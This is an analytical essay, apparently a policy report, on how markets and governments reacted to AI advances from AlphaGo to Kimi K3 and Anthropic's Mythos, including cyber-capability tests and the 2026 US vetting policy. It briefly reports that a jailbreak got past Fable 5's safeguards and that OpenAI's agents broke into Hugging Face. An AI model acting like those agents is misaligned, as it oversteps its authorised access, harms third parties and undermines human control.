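The sharpest falls in the autumn of 2026 followed company reports and forecasts, not the release of a new model. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported slower growth in search advertising, and the next day Intel's fell 29% after it forecast weak sales of personal computers. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, a Wall Street Journal article (Lang and Uberti, 2026), describes investors worrying about dwindling cash at companies spending heavily on AI.

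The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, about three times as much as around R1 or K3 (KIRO 7, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). Nvidia fell 9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). Two days earlier, Democrats had made large gains in the midterm elections, and voters had backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

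The election made it more likely that companies would struggle to build or pay for data centres. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record.

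But the election may not be the whole explanation. Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the market had just had its best day in three months, the day after the vote. Investors may have needed another day to work out what the results meant, or may have been reacting to existing worries about debt and spending.

In either case, the news was about financing and regulation more than about what AI could do. The best models were ahead of Epoch's trend that autumn. Financing affects later progress, because companies need data centres to train and run their models. But a fall of this kind suggests that investors expected less profit from AI or a slower expansion, which is different from discovering that AI has become more dangerous.

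The Nasdaq fell 147 points, roughly half a percent, on 14 September after AI executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

### Profit and danger

Investors may have priced in much of AI's steady improvement while remaining open to surprises about costs, competitors and regulation. Most releases by leading companies move exposed shares by only a percent or two. But the premise that AI is priced in is too strong, because investors with every incentive to follow the industry misjudged it badly enough for Nvidia to lose 17% of its value in a day and Zhipu 35% in two.

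Even perfectly accurate prices would not measure how worried a government should be about a new AI capability, because investors care about its effect on profits, while officials may care about it for other reasons. A model that could break into military networks might make its developer more valuable, since the armed forces would pay for it and for protection against it. A model that helped terrorists design a virus might not affect anyone's expected profits until somebody used it.

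Prices are an especially poor measure of fears of extinction because, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, no investor would value a payment made after human extinction. If investors came to think extinction more likely, the prices of two bonds that mature at the same time would fall by the same proportion, so comparing them would not show the change. Comparing AI shares with other shares would be little better.

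A market fall can help cause alarm. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value in a single day. Few people could judge the model itself, but the loss had a definite date and anyone could understand it, and newspapers around the world reported it.

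## Government reactions to AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The day before Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that DeepSeek's R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Others had used the phrase about AlphaGo years earlier, and it returned when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChatGPT is included here because it changed public discussion of AI more than any other release, although people did not usually compare it to Sputnik. Governments' actions in the year after each event are a better guide to their alarm than commentators' labels, provided the measures were not already under way.

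### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Go has so many possible moves that the methods behind champion chess programs had failed at it. AlphaGo instead learned which moves were promising, first from human games and then by playing against itself.

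The result surprised specialists, though they had some warning. In January 2016 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The company described this as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. Most professional players still expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo that March.

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, made the best-known case that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment. He wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched the Seoul match, and that the government published an AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

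The dates do not fit the simplest version of this story, because Chinese officials were working on AI policy before either match.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council, China's cabinet, includes AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy |
| Around the end of 2015 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering begins a study of national AI strategy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol; the new five-year plan, drafted before the match, mentions AI |
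| May 2016 | Four government agencies publish a three-year AI plan |
| February 2017 | The science ministry adds AI to its major research projects for 2030 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its national AI plan |

The Wuzhen match came far too late to have prompted the plan, but the Seoul match may have made it bigger. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had deeply impressed politicians. One of them, Zha Hongbin of Peking University, said discussions became broader and more concrete afterwards. American government reports on AI, published in October 2016, may also have influenced Chinese planners. The analyst Elsa Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers had taken a close interest in AlphaGo because it suggested that a machine could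 outplay a human commander in a complex contest.

The Chinese authorities do not seem to have wanted public alarm. They stopped Chinese websites from showing Ke Jie's match against AlphaGo live, whereas American broadcasters had played Sputnik's beep on launch night. China's AI plan set targets for a whole industry and left much of the spending to local governments and companies, so it was not strictly a crash programme.

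South Korea reacted faster. On 17 March 2016, two days after the Seoul match ended, its government announced a trillion won (about $860 million) for AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. But *Nature* reported that a research centre was already being planned and that it was unclear how much of the money was new.

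### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

ChatGPT's main novelty was that anyone could use it. Developers had been able to use similar models from OpenAI for months, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called ChatGPT's techniques "not particularly innovative". Its popularity surprised even OpenAI, which had presented it as a research preview. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

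Governments took much longer to respond than users did. In the United States, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Developers had to tell the government before training such a model, explain how they would reduce its risks and share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or copy itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

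Britain set up a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023. In November it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. Britain also turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to test new models. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. Companies offering chatbots to the public had to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments, and their products had to respect "core socialist values".

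These governments had little reason to answer ChatGPT with a crash programme. An American company had made it, so Washington had no foreign rival to catch, and private investors were already paying for faster progress. The most prominent warnings in 2023, including a statement on the risk of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were about a danger from the technology itself, which spending public money to build it faster would not have reduced. ChatGPT looked more like Sputnik to the Chinese government, and in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI. But Chinese officials also worried about what chatbots would say to the public.

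Some government action on AI predated ChatGPT. China had finalised rules on AI-generated text, images and video five days before ChatGPT's release, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Biden's order is harder to explain without ChatGPT, but by then there were other influences, including GPT-4, released in March 2023. Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had also found plenty to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

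In November 2024, two years after ChatGPT, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the proposal closest to a crash programme. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse) to reach AGI and win a race with China, but no programme of that kind followed.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1, cost far less to use, and was free to download. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, fit the expected trend of falling costs and roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. Amodei ran a competing company and wanted tighter chip controls, but Epoch's measurements also support the view that R1 was not a sudden advance.

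Many readers mistook DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for the full cost of creating V3. DeepSeek had multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train the model by a rental price of $2 an hour. That is a sensible way to price a training run, but RUSI's commentary noted that hardware, staff and experiments made the total much higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. Both figures can be correct, because a company has to own or rent many chips and try many ideas that fail before it can do one cheap training run.

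President Trump said on 27 January that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Officials also questioned whether DeepSeek had done the work itself. According to Michigan Public (2026), David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, suggested that it had copied American models. The alleged method is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another.

Officials considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence, and drafted rules on open models under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies discussed a public warning. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only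 if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials, who feared that regulation would stifle innovation, stopped all four.

The measures that the government did take pointed in different directions.

| Date | American measure | Effect on China's access to chips or customers |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | The Navy, NASA and several states bar staff from using DeepSeek on work devices | Less access |
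| April 2025 | New licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Less access, until a reversal in July |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports | More access |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, which encourages American open models and data centres | Little direct effect |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in government science | Little direct effect |
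| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, instead of near-automatic refusal | More access |

The May decision left it unclear for almost a year whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy advanced chips, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. An industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached companies linked to China in that time. The January rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect almost exactly a year after R1's release. It made better chips easier for China to buy, which the US government would hardly have done if it had feared Chinese AI as much as Congress had feared Soviet rockets.

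Trump's Genesis order came closest to the language of a crash programme, comparing the project's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But Genesis was meant to help scientists use AI, and an executive order cannot appropriate new money. Trump had ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January 2025, before alarm over R1 had spread beyond specialists. Two days earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a privately financed plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The Action Plan and Stargate would probably both have happened without R1.

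Officials later had some reason for calm. In September 2025 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones, were less secure and even cost more. It also found that they were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI. In June 2026 the government was still holding off on Entity List restrictions for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with China (Malay Mail (2026)).

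### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 upset Washington's assumptions about how far behind China was in AI. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April 2026, CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks.

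Anyone following Chinese AI closely had seen warnings. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it found that the model still trailed American ones but that more Chinese companies were building models near the frontier.

How far K3 had closed the gap depended on the test.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' office-work rating | 1543 | Fable 5: 1574; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1501 |
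| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157.3 | Trend on that date: 163.4 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Best American models: step 28.5 |
| Full control of a target program, out of 41 known flaws | 0 | Best American models: 20 on average |

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second only to Fable 5 on realistic office tasks. Axios reported that K3 was priced 40% below Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 to run on those tasks and took nearly an hour on each.

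The two hacking results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. The simulation had no defenders, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. A government could reasonably have judged K3 less capable than the headlines implied and still have worried about who would use it.

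Officials spoke more harshly after Kimi K3's release than they had after R1. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to American chips, but an official said talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charge and argued that the practice was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

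The charge of theft also gave the administration a way to punish a Chinese company without discouraging open-weight models, which many American businesses used. The administration therefore defended ordinary distillation and open models in the same statements that condemned Moonshot. An accusation of copying also makes a rival's success less frightening, because it implies that the rival still depends on the leader. American observers could seldom reassure themselves that way about the Soviet rocket.

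The threats led to little immediate action. Senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, says that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that restrictions would entrench those two companies. After the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected nothing tougher before Xi Jinping's visit in September. In August, the administration and AI companies agreed to cooperate before new models are released. The agreement explicitly did not cover open models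 after their release, and officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese ones (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

The strongest measure, a new rule, took effect on 19 November, four months after K3. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. It also tightened controls on exports to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips would end up in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the timing to worldwide attention to chip diversion and the prospect of closer scrutiny by Congress.

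Washington was already moving towards the rule before K3, though K3 may have hastened it. The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 earlier in the year to close the remote-access loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported the promise to punish distillation in April, also before K3.

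### Whether the second Chinese release alarmed Washington less

Officials reacted more strongly to K3 than to R1, which suggests that governments do not get used to AI surprises. After R1, the president talked of a wake-up call and officials quietly dropped their plans for restrictions. After K3, cabinet members publicly threatened sanctions within a week, and officials revived measures that their colleagues had stopped in 2025.

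This does not prove that a second shock is worse than a first. K3 was closer to the best American models on several tests, and fears about AI and cybersecurity had grown since the Mythos announcement in April. Axios also attributes the change to the departure of White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and other opponents of restrictions, and to the increased influence of officials more worried about security. The White House of 2025 might have reacted more mildly to the same release.

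Officials were also alarmed about a narrower problem than in 1957. They talked about stolen technology, smuggled chips and American companies losing business, and much less about an imminent danger to the country. Nobody in the cabinet proposed a government project to build a better model, perhaps because several American companies already had one.

### How K3 and its predecessors compare with Sputnik

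The table scores each event on the five features that helped make Sputnik alarming. The scores are judgements, and AlphaGo's are from China's point of view.

| Feature | AlphaGo | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datable event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible to laypeople | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rival to attribute it to | Partly | Only for China | Yes | Yes |
| Evident military meaning | Partly | No | No | Partly |
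| Obvious remedy for the state | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

AlphaGo came from a foreign company rather than a hostile state, and its military implications were clearer to strategists than to people who watched it play Go. Kimi K3 scores lower on visibility than DeepSeek's R1 because K3's strengths were mostly in coding and office work, while R1 came with a free app that reached the top of Apple's download chart. The American government could respond to both Chinese models by restricting chips or banning products, but neither step would remove the copies that people around the world had already downloaded.

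Of Sputnik's features, the AI events most clearly lacked military significance. Sputnik implied that the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach American cities, while R1 implied only that chatbots would get cheaper. In official tests, K3 was worse at hacking than several American models. AlphaGo scores highest overall and preceded the most ambitious national plan, but China's government routinely writes industrial plans, so this one may reflect how China governs more than it reflects AlphaGo.

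Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, especially since people chose most of them because they resembled Sputnik. A fair test would include AI advances that drew little reaction. OpenAI's o1, for example, was more capable than R1 but drew far less political attention. The record on K3 is also incomplete, because by early December 2026 it had been out for less than five months.

The label "Sputnik moment" is weak evidence of alarm. In 2019, The Intercept criticised a Politico article that asked whether Chinese AI would soon produce another Sputnik moment. It objected that people who make such comparisons urge Americans to win a race without explaining what they would win. Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, called a Chinese-trained AI model today's Sputnik on 2 July 2026, two weeks before K3 came out. R1 had also become a point of comparison by then, and the South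 China Morning Post asked whether K3 was another "DeepSeek moment" (Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*).

People also use the Sputnik comparison to support opposite policies. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues against a crackdown on Chinese models, partly because developers elsewhere would keep using them. Three people who reacted to K3 without using the phrase differed just as much, and each used the model to support a view he already held. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that Sacks blamed American regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned a trillion dollars of American spending.

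A measure that follows an event may have been in preparation for years, so evidence about its drafts is more useful than its date. The best such evidence in these four cases is Zha's recollection that AlphaGo made China's discussions broader and more concrete. This suggests that the match changed the scale of a plan that was coming anyway, much as Sputnik brought money and urgency to reforms that American scientists had already worked out.

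## The Mythos model and the capability demonstrations of 2026

The AI model that most alarmed Washington in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April, three months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. It was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. President Trump had started his term by scrapping rules on AI, but by mid-June his administration's restrictions had led Anthropic to withdraw two of the most capable models in the world.

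### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a company's network, an attacker finds a flaw in a program, writes code that exploits it, and repeats this on one machine after another until they reach something valuable. Because the attack takes several stages, a small gain in reliability at each stage can have a large effect on whether it succeeds.

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing. The project gave companies that write or run much of the world's software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair their programs before attackers had a comparable one. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. The company attributes this to the model's general skill with software,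 since a model that can work out how to change a complex program can also find its weaknesses.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tested the model. It found the model clearly more capable than earlier ones, including at linking the stages of an attack on a simulated company network. Such simulations have no defenders to remove an intruder, so they are a better guide to poorly protected networks than to well-guarded ones.

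It is unclear from public measurements whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend in general ability. Officials were reacting to one ability, which had obvious uses for criminals and hostile states.

### Washington's response from April to June

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell call in finance leaders | None |
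| 17 April | Officials meet Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei | None |
| 6 May | A White House adviser suggests approving models before release, and the chief of staff disowns the idea that evening | None |
| Late May | Trump drops a planned executive order on vetting | None |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version | Voluntary vetting |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models | Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
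| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restriction | Anthropic accepts conditions on future releases |

Much of the early alarm was private. The Wall Street Journal described it in September, as summarised in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). Senior officials held urgent calls around the clock for days, and one called the episode a "red flashing light". Bessent feared that cyberattacks using AI could destabilise the banks. The Journal's sources were anonymous and recalling events from months earlier, but reporting from the time supports their account. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reported in April that Bessent and Powell had hastily convened their meeting three days after the announcement.

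The administration was partly to blame for its own surprise. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain because the company would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bailey (2026) points out in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* that a company can hardly keep officials informed about its next model when they treat it like a foreign adversary. About two weeks after the announcement, the government's main civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, still had no access to Mythos, so the officials responsible for defending networks knew less about the model than Anthropic's commercial partners did.

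Officials then spent weeks disagreeing about what to do. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The next day, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that models might have to go through an approval process like the one for new drugs. By that evening, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was promising to empower innovators rather than bureaucracy.

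The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with industry. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May after the White House had already invited AI executives. The Journal's sources said that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had talked him out of it, which angered Wiles and Bessent. They then persuaded Trump to sign a reduced version of the order.

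### The order of 2 June

The signed White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a vetting system. They would first develop a secret test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

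Every step was voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in its vetting section authorises a compulsory licence. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft Trump dropped in May had allowed up to 90 days of access, and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

The rest of the order was about defence. It directed agencies to protect their own systems first and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs. It provided no new money. Agencies were to act "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the budget office was to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that find flaws.

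### The restriction of 12 June

The voluntary approach lasted ten days before the government imposed a mandatory restriction. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told senior officials on 12 June about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. The government responded by barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the newest version of the restricted model. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. The company did not think the jailbreak justified the restriction.

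The Stimson Center also raises the possibility that the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude freely. The public evidence cannot rule this out. Amazon's warning on the same day makes a security motive plausible also, and officials could have had both.

When the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". Companies are formally free to release their models, but in practice they must meet standards that officials write in secret.

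Will Rinehart recalls telling someone from the national security world that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade. The person laughed and replied, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart found the remark fundamentally true. It isn't literally true, since President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023. But Trump had revoked that order, and Mythos changed the minds of people who had supported the revocation. Their change of mind is better evidence of alarm than another statement from someone who had always been worried.

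### Senator Warner's claim

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, made the most dramatic claim about Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. He said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and cited General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, as his source.

An American official gave the Associated Press a less alarming account in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test government systems, and Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the government was testing its own defences and that there was no intrusion from outside.

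The correction matters because finding a flaw is only the first stage of an attack. But it rests on one unnamed official, and the NSA declined to comment, so it is still unclear how serious the flaws were or whether Mythos later exploited any of them. Even the milder account would worry anyone responsible for secret networks. Like Senator Russell, who called Soviet rockets "the ultimate weapon", Warner was a well-informed politician who overstated what a real capability could already do.

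### Whether the alarm was hype

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported on 1 July that a security expert had dismissed its warnings as "pure hype". Anthropic did stand to gain from the warnings, because calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable, and because the company was presenting itself as more responsible than OpenAI and xAI. At first, hardly anyone except its partners could check the claims.

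In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives raised a more technical objection in a letter asking the government to lift its restriction. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good". Many signatories regularly used other models for the same work.

The best evidence against the charge of hype comes from people who used the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that its team had fixed more security bugs in April with Mythos than in the previous 15 months combined. This count does not measure how dangerous the bugs were, or how much of the increase came from people working harder. But they were real flaws in a widely used program, and Mozilla was reporting on its own software. The administration's response is also evidence, because officials did not dismiss Anthropic's claims despite having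 strong reasons to do so. They had blacklisted the company a month earlier and disliked regulation.

The experts' letter is weaker evidence of hype than it may seem. Its signatories wanted the models back because they were so useful for defence. They also wrote it two months after the announcement, when OpenAI had already released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar skills. The letter is therefore weak evidence about whether Mythos was unique in April. If other models were nearly as good then, officials had less reason to single out Anthropic but more reason to worry about hacking with AI in general.

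People who accept that the ability was real still disagree about how to respond. The Stimson Center argues that restricting access gains only a little time, because open-weight models tend to catch up within six to nine months, and that governments should use that time to repair software. Finding flaws faster helps little without enough staff to fix them.

### September's alarm

Officials remained worried after the restriction ended. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which deepened officials' fears of models operating outside human control. According to the Journal, Wiles, Bessent and others had been meeting almost daily since the June order. White House teams studied how hostile governments might use AI against power grids and water systems, and health officials joined discussions of biological weapons.

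The alarm became public in September. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, traces it to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. The heads of AI companies called for slower development. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow the race. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the average member of Congress had probably known little about what was going on in AI.

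A resignation reveals no new capability, so this episode looks more like a cascade than a response to a demonstration. Many officials were already anxious, and one person's public act may have made it easier for others to speak. Sacks instead suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Both accounts can be true, because Granovetter's model doesn't depend on whether the first person to act is sincere.

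On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", while his administration was divided over whether to restrain the technology (Raw Story, *Existential threat divides White House*, 2026). In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) expected Trump's position to bring him into conflict with industry leaders and Congress. The Journal reported that Trump also rejected a coordinated slowdown because he thought the United States had to stay ahead of China.

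Eisenhower was similarly calm in public in October 1957, and in both cases the president's subordinates were more worried than he was. But Eisenhower was calm about Soviet missiles because he had seen secret photographs. Trump's reported reason was that slowing down would be worse, which concerns the remedy as much as the danger.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September Trump met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI.

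The force is smaller than its name suggests. It is a task force that coordinates the government's work on AI and consults consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads it. The other members named in the announcement are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

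The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have, and neither account of its founding mentions a budget. NASA, by contrast, began with an act of Congress. The force's stated purpose was to keep America in the lead, but it had no evident means of building anything. It may still matter, because officials who can reach the president directly can settle disputes like the one that delayed the order in May.

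### Proofs and broken ciphers

In the autumn of 2026 AI produced results that mathematicians had sought for decades. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859.

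Two other November results were in theoretical computer science. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones on certain problems. OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

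These results were public and dated, and some came with proofs that a computer could check. They quickly changed academic life. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work, because AI had made it easy to write papers without understanding them. But no government is known to have held emergency meetings about these mathematical results.

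The reaction was different when AI found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

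Finding the proofs and finding the weaknesses take much the same skill. Most modern cryptography depends on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. A mathematician who finds a shortcut for reversing it may be able to read secret messages or forge signatures. Such a shortcut can help a spy, unlike one for multiplying tables of numbers, which saves computing time.

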